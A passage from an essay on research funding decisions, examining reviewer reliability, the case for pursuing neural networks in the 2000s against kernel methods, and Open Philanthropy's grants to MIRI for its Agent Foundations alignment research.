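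Virmajoki sets aside how likely each scenario is, because an unlikely crisis may still be worth preparing for. But a funder has to consider likelihood. If maintaining a rival programme costs 2 units and would save 50 in a crisis, it is worthwhile only if the chance of a crisis is above 4 per cent. The funder needs some reason to think the chance is higher than that, though not an exact figure. Otherwise one could justify almost any programme by imagining a future in which it would be useful.

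Scenarios are more helpful when they rest on claims that researchers can check. Virmajoki cites Baptiste Bedessem and Stéphanie Ruphy, who argue in a 2019 paper that surprises are more common when scientists control conditions less tightly, when they study varied objects by varied methods, and when no single theory dominates the field. If they are right, a funder who wants unexpected discoveries can choose these conditions without knowing what the discoveries will be. They also argue that problems from outside science can make surprises more likely, contrary to the common view that only free basic research produces them.

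### What reviewers can be trusted to do

There is little direct evidence that reviewers can tell sound applications from seriously flawed ones, although Fang and colleagues report general agreement that they can. Funders hardly ever support proposals that reviewers consider hopeless, so there are few results to check. Among the grants that the NIH did fund, those with better scores did not produce fewer little-cited papers.

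About 1 per cent of the NIH's funded grants had percentiles worse than 50, usually because officials had made an exception. Among these, the grants with the worst scores received more citations than the others. The officials evidently had information or judgement that the scores did not reflect, so it makes sense to let someone overrule a bad score occasionally. Reviewers also underrated Marshall's discovery, one of the most important in their field. The Australian Gastroenterology Society accepted most of the submissions it received in 1983 but rejected his.

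When reviewers object to a proposal, a funder should give more weight to objections about present facts than to predictions of failure. If a reviewer says that the sample is too small or that the necessary instrument does not exist, colleagues can check the claim immediately, and the applicant can answer it or change the plan. An objection that the idea will lead nowhere is a forecast, and the evidence gives little reason to trust such forecasts about individual projects.

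The success of a whole research programme is even harder to foresee. NIH reviewers compare projects that last a few years and mostly use established methods, and the agency can check the reviewers' scores against thousands of results. Someone deciding whether to back a new programme may have to wait decades for the outcome and has few similar cases to learn from.

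## Did neural networks deserve pursuit in the 2000s?

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, but in the early 2000s most researchers had lost interest in them. The later success of neural networks doesn't show that the majority was wrong or that the few who persisted chose well, because whether they chose well depends on what people knew at the time.

An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. It learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between the units until its outputs match a set of examples. Its main rivals were support vector machines and other kernel methods, which classify a new case by comparing it with stored examples. They were accurate, had few settings to adjust, and used a training procedure that was certain to find the best solution, which many researchers valued highly.

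The narrow claim people could accept about neural networks was that they were among the best methods available for tasks such as reading handwriting. A broader claim was that networks with many layers would turn out to be the best approach to vision, speech and language in general.

### About 2000: a method that could read digits

The best evidence for neural networks came from handwriting recognition. At Bell Labs in the late 1980s, Yann LeCun developed the convolutional network, which detects the same small features at every position in an image and so can recognise a digit that has moved slightly. By 1998 LeCun's group had tested several versions on MNIST, a public set of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The best-known version misread 0.95 per cent of the test digits, or 0.8 per cent when also trained on distorted copies of the training digits. A standard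 support vector machine misread 1.4 per cent, but a more elaborate one also trained on altered copies matched the network's 0.8 per cent.

The support vector machine did this without any built-in knowledge of images. Scrambling the pixels of every digit in the same way would not have hurt the standard version's performance, whereas a convolutional network uses information about which pixels are neighbours. A reader in 2000 could reasonably have thought that the support vector machine was the more general method.

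Convolutional networks had also succeeded in banks, which began using them to read cheques in June 1996. In a test on 646 business cheques, the system read 82 per cent correctly, misread 1 per cent and left the other 17 per cent to human operators. Its predecessor had read only 68 per cent correctly with the same error rate. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes the journalist Cade Metz, who wrote that LeCun's system at one point read more than 10 per cent of all cheques deposited in the United States.

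A less obvious sign of promise was that bigger networks made fewer errors. LeCun's 1989 network had about 2,600 adjustable connection strengths and misread 1.7 per cent of the MNIST digits. A later one had 17,000 and misread 1.1 per cent, and a third had 60,000 and misread 0.95 per cent. Errors also fell as the number of training digits rose from 15,000 to 60,000. In 1998, LeCun and his colleagues predicted that the networks' advantage over other methods would grow as datasets did.

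But all of this evidence concerned characters on paper. Researchers had little success with neural networks on larger, more complex images. Adding layers did not seem to help either, except in convolutional networks. Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, admitted that until very recently experimenters had often found deep networks no better, and sometimes worse, than networks with one or two hidden layers (layers between input and output). Work on neural networks had stalled after the early 1990s, so kernel methods were the better choice by Laudan's criterion of rate of progress.

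In 2000, people had good reason to accept the narrow claim but not the broad one. The approach still deserved work from several groups because it had produced a commercial product, its results improved with size, and larger images were an obvious next test. The evidence did not justify most of the field joining them.

### 2006 and 2007: deeper networks and an argument against shallow ones

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two colleagues found a way to train deeper networks. They trained each layer in turn, without labels, to capture the main features of its input well enough to reconstruct it. This step became known as unsupervised pretraining. Their deep belief network misclassified 1.25 per cent of the MNIST digits, compared with 1.4 per cent for a support vector machine. Neither system had built-in knowledge of images.

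That is a difference of only 15 digits out of 10,000. If the two methods' errors were independent, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about

√(125 + 140) ≈ 16,

so the result did not establish that the network was more accurate. With further training on the labels, the error rate fell to 0.95 per cent. The gap of 45 digits is much harder to put down to luck, but MNIST was already an easy test. The result mattered mainly because it showed that people could train a deep network that was not convolutional and do well with it.

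A year later Bengio and LeCun argued that kernel methods would never scale up to the harder tasks. Part of their argument concerns depth. A kernel method works in two steps, comparing a new case with stored examples and then adding up the results. Some calculations become enormous when they are limited to two steps. To check whether a string of *N* binary digits contains an odd number of 1s, a deep circuit can combine the digits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, using *N* − 1 simple gates. A standard two-layer circuit needs 2^(*N*−1) separate terms. For 20 digits, that is 19 gates against 524,288 terms.

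Bengio and LeCun also pointed out that the most common kernel methods are local, which means that their answer for a new image depends mostly on the training images that resemble it. Imagine that an object's appearance can vary in *d* independent ways, such as position, angle and lighting, and that the full range of variation is *R* in each. If one training image covers only a range *r*, the number of images needed is roughly

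(*R* / *r*)^*d*.

If *R* is ten times *r*, a local method needs about 100 images for two kinds of variation and a million for six. A network that learned each kind of variation separately might need far fewer.

The argument shows that shallow methods are hopeless for some tasks, but not that recognising objects is one of them or that a deep network could learn to do it. To support those claims, Bengio and LeCun relied on experiments with NORB, a collection of photographs of 50 toys in five categories. The programs learned from 25 of the toys and then classified the other 25. On plain backgrounds, a support vector machine misclassified 11.6 per cent of the images and a convolutional network about 6 per cent. When the toys appeared at varying positions and sizes among other objects, the error rates were 43.3 and 7.2 per cent. Random guessing would have been wrong about 83 per cent of the time.

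Some of this evidence was available earlier. *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting* (LeCun, Huang and Bottou, 2004) reported error rates on plain backgrounds of around 13 per cent for support vector machines and 7 per cent for convolutional networks. On cluttered images, support vector machines proved impractical, while convolutional networks had an error rate of 14 per cent.

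The comparison was less fair than it appears. LeCun's group had built the dataset, and it gave the support vector machine raw pixels. Researchers in computer vision normally extracted hand-designed features from an image first and gave those to the classifier. Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that they had expected the poor result, since most of the pixels belonged to the background. When they gave a support vector machine the features that the network had learned, the error rate on the cluttered images fell to 5.9 per cent. This suggests that the network's advantage came from the features it learned.

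Some people apparently suspected that only LeCun could get convolutional networks to work. In *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?* (2007), LeCun replied by pointing to Mike O'Neill, a programmer who had published his own version online. Patrice Simard and colleagues had provided stronger evidence in 2003, when they reached an error rate of 0.4 per cent on MNIST with a convolutional network of their own design.

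By 2007 there was still too little evidence to accept the broad claim, since nobody had shown that deep networks were the best method for ordinary photographs. But the case for working on them was much stronger than in 2000. Hinton's group had shown a way around a long-standing obstacle, and Bengio and LeCun had given a specific reason to expect the rival methods to have difficulty. More groups should have joined then, even without believing the approach would succeed.

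### 2012: the ImageNet competition

The decisive test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group began building at Princeton in 2007. From 2010 Li ran an annual competition with 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. A program could give five answers for each image and was marked correct if one was right. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the previous year's.

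In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet competition. It was right 85 per cent of the time, ten percentage points better than the 2011 winner, and made about two-fifths fewer errors. It had eight layers, one more than LeCun's 1998 network, but 60 million connection strengths instead of 60,000. The team trained it on two graphics processors, chips designed for video games.

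Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher who had doubted that neural networks could compete, was at the workshop where the team presented the result. He recalled in Communications of the ACM that everyone was impressed, but they did not know whether the success would extend to finding objects within an image, or whether other groups could repeat it. Sceptics and believers returned to their laboratories to find out, and within a year or two they had clear evidence of both.

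In October 2012, computer vision researchers were therefore right to accept that a large convolutional network was the best available method for classifying whole photographs, but they had good reason to wait another year or two before accepting more than that. Working on the approach no longer needed much defence, and the sceptics who went home to test it were pursuing it without yet accepting it.

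### Did the evidence already exist?

Malik thinks the researchers who kept working on neural networks before 2012 had little success on the benchmarks that mattered to the field. LeCun disagrees. After he, Hinton and Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, he told Communications of the ACM that people abandoned neural networks between the mid-1990s and mid-2000s even though there was already evidence that they worked.

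Both descriptions are accurate, but they refer to different tests. Computer vision researchers took Caltech-101, an earlier dataset of Li's, seriously. It had 101 categories but only about 9,000 images. LeCun (2008) reported in *Deep Learning* that an ordinary convolutional network trained on 30 labelled images per category classified just 20 per cent of the test images correctly. Unsupervised learning raised the figure to 54 per cent, but a system with hand-designed features reached 59 per cent.

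| Test | Labelled training images per category | Errors of the rival method | Errors of the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | about 6,000 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| NORB toys, plain background | 4,860 | 11.6% | about 6% |
| NORB toys, cluttered background | 48,600 | 43.3% | 7.2% |
| Caltech-101 photographs | 30 | 41% | 80%, or 46% with unsupervised learning |
| ImageNet photographs, 2012 | about 1,400 | 25% | 15% |

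The networks were ahead on every test with more than a thousand labelled images per category and far behind on the one with 30. The tests differ in other ways too, so the table isn't proof that the number of images made the difference. But LeCun himself said in 2008 that deep networks did well with many labelled examples and badly with few.

Malik once told Hinton that computer vision researchers would be convinced only by results on the real-world datasets they used. That was a reasonable standard for accepting neural networks, since a method that reads digits may be useless for photographs, but a poor one for deciding whether anyone should work on them. Malik now agrees that the Caltech-101 dataset did not have enough training data, so a bad result on it was weak evidence of what networks could do with more.

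### What CIFAR paid for

While most researchers worked on other methods, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), funded by governments and private donors, deliberately backed neural networks. It had given Hinton a fellowship in 1987. According to CIFAR's *Our Story*, he approached the institute with a new idea in the early 2000s, and by early 2004 he was leading a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, reports that the programme's members wanted to understand how the brain learns and interprets visual information, and use what they found to build machines that learn in similar ways.

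The programme had few members. CIFAR and Bengio between them name about a dozen early ones, including LeCun, Bengio and Andrew Ng of Stanford University. The programme held its first summer school in 2005, a week in Toronto for 28 participants chosen by competition. In an August 2006 talk for the institute, LeCun (2006) argued that convolutional networks already beat kernel methods at recognising handwriting, faces and everyday objects.

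CIFAR seems to have paid mainly for bringing these people together. In their 2007 paper, Bengio and LeCun thank the programme for making their discussions with Hinton possible. They credit the project's funding to other sources, including the US National Science Foundation and Canada's national research council for science and engineering. A funder can support an unpopular programme this way without paying for each member's laboratory, if the members can get money elsewhere.

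Meetings probably helped this group more than they would have helped researchers working on kernel methods. Supporters of neural networks were scattered across several universities, whereas a supporter of a popular approach can find colleagues and students in almost any department. The summer school also brought in young researchers, whom the group needed to keep its work going.

### Disbelief, or too few researchers?

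Supporters of neural networks remember the 2000s as a hostile time. Bengio writes in Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* that negative attitudes made it hard to publish and even to persuade graduate students to work in the area. Malik recalls a joke that a paper with "neural networks" in its title was less likely to get into NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The Understanding AI article reports that its author took a course on artificial intelligence at Princeton in 2008, while Li was building ImageNet in the same building, and came away thinking neural networks were a backwater.

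These first-hand accounts come mostly from people whose approach later succeeded, and a joke is weak evidence. LeCun and his colleagues did present their 2004 results at a leading computer vision conference, and in 2006 NIPS accepted at least two papers on training deep networks. To find out whether reviewers treated neural networks unfairly, we would need to know how many similar papers they rejected and why.

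Reviewers' reasons for rejecting neural network papers matter because only some are fair. It is fair to reject a paper because its experiments are weak. But a reviewer who rejects it because they think neural networks will probably not succeed in the end is applying a standard for acceptance to a decision about pursuit. We cannot tell from Bengio's and Malik's recollections which happened more often.

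Few people were working on deep networks. Malik names only four researchers who persisted: Bengio, Hinton, LeCun and Jürgen Schmidhuber. There were others, but Bengio and LeCun wrote in 2007 that deep networks rarely appeared in the machine learning literature, and that even most research on neural networks used a single hidden layer. The argument for dividing researchers among rival programmes implies that a few more people would probably have achieved more on deep networks than on kernel methods, which already had many researchers, even if deep networks had only a modest chance of success.

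The field therefore erred mainly in how it divided its effort. Until 2012, researchers could reasonably doubt the broad claim and still want more people to test it.

In his 2007 talk LeCun accused machine learning researchers of wavering between "defeatism" and "denial", terms he took from Hinton. Denial was the belief that kernel methods could learn anything, so nobody needed an alternative. This was a mistake about the evidence, since a method that can learn a task in principle may need an impossible number of examples. Defeatism meant giving up on general methods and designing features by hand for each task. Bengio and LeCun granted that this often gave quick results from little data. It was a sensible choice for a researcher who needed results soon, but a bad one for the field if almost everybody made it.

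### Reasons that turned out to be wrong

Some of the reasons for working on neural networks in the 2000s turned out to be weak. Supporters put much of their effort into unsupervised pretraining, and LeCun said in 2008 that they needed such methods because labelled images were scarce. But the network that won in 2012 learned from labelled images alone, using backpropagation. This method, which Hinton and two colleagues had popularised in 1986, works backwards from a network's errors to correct each connection.

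There were already hints that pretraining might matter less than its supporters thought. On MNIST it lowered the error rate of one convolutional network from 0.7 to 0.6 per cent, or from 0.49 to 0.39 per cent when the network also learned from distorted digits. Simard's group had reached 0.4 per cent without it. Pretraining made a large difference only when labels were scarce, as with Caltech-101, so people could have guessed that more labels would make it unnecessary. Much later, language models learned from vast amounts of unlabelled text, but by predicting the next word rather than by training one layer at a time.

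This does not show that working on pretraining was a mistake. Raising the success rate on Caltech-101 from 20 to 54 per cent was a good reason to continue, and nobody knew that ImageNet was coming. The work also kept together a group that later found other improvements. Bengio describes two of these, a simpler calculation inside each unit and random noise in the signals during training. Malik lists techniques of both kinds among the innovations that came before the 2012 result.

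Data and computing power raise a more serious doubt about how much credit the persistent few deserve. Li was hardly thinking about neural networks when she started ImageNet. A mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far". She and her student Jia Deng calculated that labelling the images with undergraduates' help would take more than 18 years. An online marketplace for small tasks let them do it in two. In 2006 Nvidia released software that let scientists run other calculations on its graphics processors. Investors were unimpressed, and by the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 per cent. According to Bengio, the processors made training neural networks about ten times faster.

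Understanding AI finds that, apart from size, the 2012 network differed little in design from LeCun's networks of the 1990s. If so, doubling the number of neural network researchers in 2004 might not have brought the breakthrough much sooner. The models for dividing researchers among programmes assume that a programme's chance of success depends on how many people work on it, but the success of neural networks also depended on work done outside the programme.

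But data alone were not enough. The winners of 2010 and 2011 used the same competition images with support vector machines and made little progress. Bengio and LeCun had warned in 2007 that the computation needed to train most kernel methods grows at least with the square of the number of examples, so ten times as many images would take at least a hundred times as much computation. LeCun's group had said in 1998 that larger datasets would favour neural networks. Nobody could have known that Li would supply the data and Nvidia the computing power, but supporters of neural networks had correctly identified that they needed both.

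### Programmes that looked promising and did not deliver

Knowing that neural networks succeeded can make every early sign of promise look like a reason why they had to. Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, quotes Hinton as saying that his Nobel prize means "we were right". In the same profile, Hinton advises researchers to look for something others are doing wrong and to keep a belief until they understand why it is mistaken. This advice worked well for him, but supporters of a hopeless programme can also follow it for the rest of their careers.

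A useful comparison is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people enter facts and rules by hand. Like the supporters of neural networks, Lenat could explain why the results would come late, since the system had to know a great deal before it could learn easily by itself. Cyc found some practical uses but did not produce general common sense. Bengio, who was working on a rival approach, says more broadly that attempts to make computers intelligent with elaborate databases of facts had little success.

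Hierarchical temporal memory was more similar to deep learning. Jeff Hawkins co-founded Numenta in 2005 to develop it. The system had layers, learned without labels, and was modelled on the brain, all of which people saw as merits in deep belief networks. It never became a serious competitor in recognising images or speech.

Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT developed a third hierarchical model, HMAX, which also imitated the visual system. In the results that LeCun presented in 2008, a version of HMAX classified 56 per cent of the Caltech-101 images correctly, slightly more than the convolutional network with unsupervised learning and far more than the one without. A funder who relied on that benchmark would have preferred HMAX, but later image recognition was not based on it.

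In 2004, outsiders could have told neural networks apart from Cyc by checking their records. Banks were using convolutional networks, whose error rates had fallen as the networks and datasets grew, while Cyc had no comparable record of beating other methods on public tests after twenty years of work. Numenta did not yet exist. HMAX is harder to tell apart from neural networks because its supporters could also point to good results. LeCun objected that it mostly stored templates and did not really learn its features, but that counted against HMAX only for people who already believed that learned features were better.

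We should not rely too much on these differences, because we are looking for them already knowing the outcome. With one famous success and a few famous disappointments, it's nearly always possible to find something that sets the success apart. Similarly, CIFAR presents its support for neural networks as a success story, but to judge how well it chooses programmes we would also have to count the ones it supported that led nowhere.

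MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) suggests looking for the next big thing among clever people working on ideas that don't really work yet. That describes neural networks in 2004, but it also describes Cyc. The article also shows that such forecasts are hard even for someone with Hinton's record. It raised the possibility that the deep learning revolution was nearly over, and it included Hinton's sketch of his next big idea, a way of organising networks into "capsules". Neural networks have advanced enormously since then, while capsules have not come into wide use.

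### What a funder should have done in 2004

A funder in 2004 could not have known that neural networks would succeed. Suppose that ten programmes looked about equally promising and only one of them would succeed. The funder would have to back all ten to be sure of including the right one, which would be worthwhile only if the success were worth more than ten times the cost of each programme. This reasoning supports backing several programmes on a small scale, but not moving most of the field's money into any one of them.

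Neural networks were worth pursuing in the 2000s because they could already read cheques, larger networks had steadily performed better, and there were new results on recognising toys in photographs. A sensible funder would have kept most of its machine learning budget on the methods that were working best and funded a small group of neural network researchers for about five years. CIFAR's programme was close to this. It supported researchers who already had positions and other grants, put them in touch with each other, and trained students.

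The funder should also have paid for a better test. Supporters said their networks needed more labelled images, and critics wanted results on real photographs. A set of 100,000 photographs, with 1,000 in each of 100 categories, would have addressed both demands. At the rate Li and Deng later calculated for undergraduates, labelling it would have taken about a year at most. Computers were already fast enough for a modest version of the test. Bengio and LeCun's network learned from 291,600 pairs of small images of toys in the equivalent of about four days on a one-gigahertz processor.

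People with no stake in either method should have run the comparison and let the kernel methods use hand-designed features. We do not know how the networks of 2004 would have done, but the result would have been useful either way. If the networks had still done badly with 1,000 labelled images per category, their supporters would have found it harder to blame a shortage of data.

A review in 2009 would have had more evidence. By then researchers could train deeper networks, and error rates on cluttered images of toys had roughly halved since 2004. That year Hinton's group also trained a speech recognition network on Nvidia's processors, and the quality of the results surprised him. These were good reasons to continue the work and fund more researchers and larger experiments. If error rates had stopped falling as networks and datasets grew, the funder should have ended the programme, even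 though Hinton would probably have carried on.

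## A funder backs research it doubts: Open Philanthropy and MIRI

In 2016 the American funder Open Philanthropy made a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), although most of its expert advisers doubted the research. It published its own doubts and its reasons for funding the work anyway, in detail that few funders have matched for such a decision. MIRI's programme has had no success comparable to that of neural networks, which CIFAR backed when most researchers had lost interest in them.

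Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna says in a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that the project eventually became Coefficient Giving.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making such systems safe (MIRI, 2024). From 2013 it concentrated on Agent Foundations, an early research programme in alignment (making AI systems reliably act as people intend).

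### A theory of reasoning for machines

Researchers on Agent Foundations wanted a mathematical account of good reasoning that would still apply to a machine much smarter than people. They started from gaps in existing theories. Probability theory, for example, requires that if *B* follows logically from *A*, then

*P*(*B*) ≥ *P*(*A*).

Under the standard rules of probability, anyone who is certain of the axioms of mathematics must also be certain of everything that follows from them. But nobody has calculated the 10³⁰th digit of π, for example, so a sensible person would give a probability of about 1 in 10 to the claim that it is a 5. The rules allow only 0 or 1, because a long enough calculation would settle the claim. MIRI's researchers looked for better rules for this kind of doubt, which they called logical uncertainty.

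They also studied machines that reason about themselves. An AI system that plans to rewrite its own program needs some assurance that the new version will reason correctly. Gödel's theorems rule out the simplest assurance, because no consistent proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that logic was the simplest setting in which to study a reasoner that lacks the time to work everything out. He did not expect anyone to build advanced AI out of logic, but he doubted that people could make a very capable system reliable without understanding the principles by which it reasons.

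### What the reviewers found

Before making its first grant, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for some of its best recent work and received three finished papers, a draft and an unpublished result. Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty, and the other with machines that reason about themselves.

Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Two of them read each written piece. Open Philanthropy also recruited eight outside reviewers, all but one of them professors of computer science. MIRI wanted to keep the unpublished result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda as a whole. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

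Most reviewers thought the work took some skill but were not impressed by it. One exception was the paper on self-reference, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Opinions on the draft varied widely. The advisers thought the five pieces together amounted to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

The advisers also generally doubted that making AI safe depended on solving the problems MIRI was working on. They agreed most strongly that the research would probably be of little use if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes society) before the mid-2030s. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It also concluded that other safety research had more potential, but only tentatively, because some advisers thought a well-executed version of MIRI's agenda could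 be very valuable.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more researchers, but instead gave $500,000 for one year. Its doubts went further than Edward Frankland's doubts about the atomic theory, which he at least found useful. Open Philanthropy doubted that Agent Foundations was even a good use of research money compared with the alternatives.

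### MIRI's forecast of the reviews

Before the reviews came in, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers' verdicts:

| Work | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| *Optimal Predictors* (the draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% |
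| The paper on self-reference | 10% | 65% | 25% |

MIRI also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time for the long discussions needed to understand the work. If this is true, poor reviews are only weak evidence against the agenda. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that MIRI has made real progress. Suppose also that a reviewer would be unimpressed 80 per cent of the time if it had and 90 per cent of the time if it had not. After one unimpressed review, the chance of progress is

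(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.28,

so the funder has learned almost nothing. In a field where reviewers recognise progress more easily, and would be unimpressed by it only 30 per cent of the time, the same review would lower the chance from 30 to about 13 per cent.

There was some reason to believe MIRI's forecast. Soares had explained that the first two papers in the table were interesting mainly in combination. *Inductive Coherence* describes how to respect logical relations between claims, for instance by keeping the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims from adding up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* describes how to learn from patterns, such as the apparently even spread of the digits of π. The simplest ways of doing the two did not work together, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to the unpublished result, logical induction. MIRI (2016) therefore thought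 that the reviewers had underrated both papers, and a referee who read only one of them could hardly have foreseen what it would lead to.

Some of Soares's predictions were wrong, however. He said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. One reviewer found gaps in a central proof and could not confirm the result, but suspected that MIRI could repair the proof with considerable effort. MIRI then published clarifications. Soares gave the paper on self-reference only a 10 per cent chance of a good review, but no other paper impressed its outside reviewer as much.

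Supporters of a hopeless programme could also predict that outsiders would fail to appreciate it. Researchers who ask a funder to discount bad reviews should therefore offer another way to check their progress. Soares hoped that MIRI's record of solving problems, or failing to, would make its judgement easier to assess over time. A funder could assess that judgement sooner by asking the researchers to list open problems and estimate their probability of solving each within two years.

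Even perfect reviews would have left much of the dispute unsettled. Soares traced most of his disagreement with the advisers to two questions that a referee cannot answer by checking a proof: how hard it is to align very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change what kind of AI people build first. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning AI without that understanding, and more hopeful about the influence of basic research.

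### Sorting the reasons for the grant

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for supporting MIRI despite its doubts, and only some of them favour Agent Foundations. The questions that distinguish evidence for a theory from other reasons to work on it can help sort them.

| Stated reason | Is it a reason to pursue Agent Foundations? |
|---|---|
| The funder may have misjudged the research | Yes, if success would be valuable enough |
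| Few people worked on AI risk, and MIRI had few other sources of money | Yes, if the agenda has a reasonable chance of success |
| Researchers with unusual views make the field more diverse | Yes, but other unusual approaches would do so too |
| The research might improve | Partly, because some of this hope rested on a different agenda |
| MIRI drew attention to the alignment problem early | No, this is credit for past work |
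| MIRI's staff gave a lot of time to the review | No, this is payment for their help |

A funder's doubt about its own judgement is a risky reason to back a programme, because that reason alone would favour every programme the funder fails to understand. Open Philanthropy also had more specific evidence. Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and was the most favourable to MIRI, which is some evidence that people who understand the agenda better think more of it. But he had also written a paper with MIRI researchers, and people who spend years on a subject have often done so because they already thought it important.

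Neglect and diversity are good reasons to back a research programme, and Kitcher's models make such reasons precise. Soares also relied on both. One adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate the rewards its actions will bring. Soares agreed that this was useful but expected machine learning researchers to do it anyway, so MIRI could add more by working on questions they would ignore. Open Philanthropy also guessed that most of MIRI's researchers would not otherwise have been doing safety work at a leading AI company. If so, the field lost little by having them pursue ideas that were unlikely to succeed.

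The hope that MIRI would improve was less clearly a reason to support Agent Foundations. In May 2016 MIRI had announced a second agenda, on machine learning, which the reviewers had not examined because there was hardly any work to read. Good results from the new agenda would have justified funding MIRI without making Agent Foundations any more promising. But logical induction was part of Agent Foundations, so hopes for that result did count in favour of Agent Foundations.

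Rewarding people for raising a neglected problem may be good policy, since it encourages others to do the same. MIRI's early work on alignment is also some evidence that its staff notice important problems. But neither consideration shows that the institute's current mathematics deserves more work. The payment for taking part has even less to do with the research, because a funder would owe it even to an applicant whose ideas turned out to be worthless. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this payment could account for only part of the grant, but it did not say how much of the $500,000 was for each reason, so nobody can tell what it thought the research alone was worth.

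A small grant followed by a reassessment resembles a pilot, which is useful only if it tests what is in doubt. Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI after two years and named three developments that could justify further support: a stronger and clearer case for the existing research, impressive results on machine learning, or some other new benefit. MIRI could therefore have qualified for more money without making progress on Agent Foundations.

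### When a grant looks like an endorsement

Open Philanthropy also chose the size of the grant to convey moderate support. It thought any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible. When it explained its next grant, it added that a large sum in 2016 might have suggested more confidence than it had, particularly because it had made few other grants for AI safety.

The concern is reasonable because other donors may treat a grant as evidence that the research is good. If they give because Open Philanthropy did, the programme may grow well beyond what anyone's own assessment supports. MIRI did what it could to prevent this by telling its supporters that the grant "isn't a full endorsement" and that the reviews were generally negative.

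But a funder that keeps a grant small to avoid misunderstanding may give promising work less than it deserves. It is better to publish the reasons and base the amount on the expected gain. Open Philanthropy did publish its reasons and still worried about being misunderstood, presumably because far more people see the figure than read the explanation. The problem had eased by 2017, because Open Philanthropy had funded several other groups in the field and a large grant to MIRI no longer stood out as much.

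### One very positive review

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not much less than the rate it had rejected in 2016. Open Philanthropy's main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction, which MIRI had since written up. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical claims as if they were market prices, set so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

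The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. After weighing its advisers' opinions, it was still sceptical on balance, but it now had more reason to think the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

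A funder can consistently doubt research and support it, since a grant can be worthwhile even if the research will probably fail. Suppose success would be worth 100 units and the research costs 3. If a review raises the funder's estimate of the chance of success from 2 to 5 per cent, the expected gain rises from 2 units to 5, which is enough to justify the grant.

A funder who consults enough people will eventually find an enthusiast for almost anything. With the earlier figures, one enthusiastic review would raise the chance of real progress from 30 to 46 per cent, but if four other reviewers of the same work were unimpressed, the chance would be only 35 per cent. But logical induction was a stronger result than the papers in the first review, so the earlier opinions should not count fully against it. Open Philanthropy also said it would not normally make such a grant because of one review,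 and that it relied on its original reasons as well.

The grant was for general support, so MIRI could decide how to use it. In 2017 MIRI was already moving its main effort from Agent Foundations to new projects that involved more engineering, and it kept most of those projects secret. Much of the money therefore probably paid for the new projects, although the new evidence for the grant concerned Agent Foundations.

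### Larger grants, then a change of course

Open Philanthropy's support continued to grow:

| Year | Amount | Period | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Several reasons, despite strong doubts |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Same basic case; a committee set the amount |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Same basic case; a committee set the amount |

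Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* explains that the committee combined its members' judgements to set the grant amount. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation in 2020 and reported no new evaluation of the research. According to MIRI (2020), the 2020 grant and the rest of the 2019 money came to $4.38 million a year, or about 60 per cent of its expected budget. The four grants total about $14.6 million.

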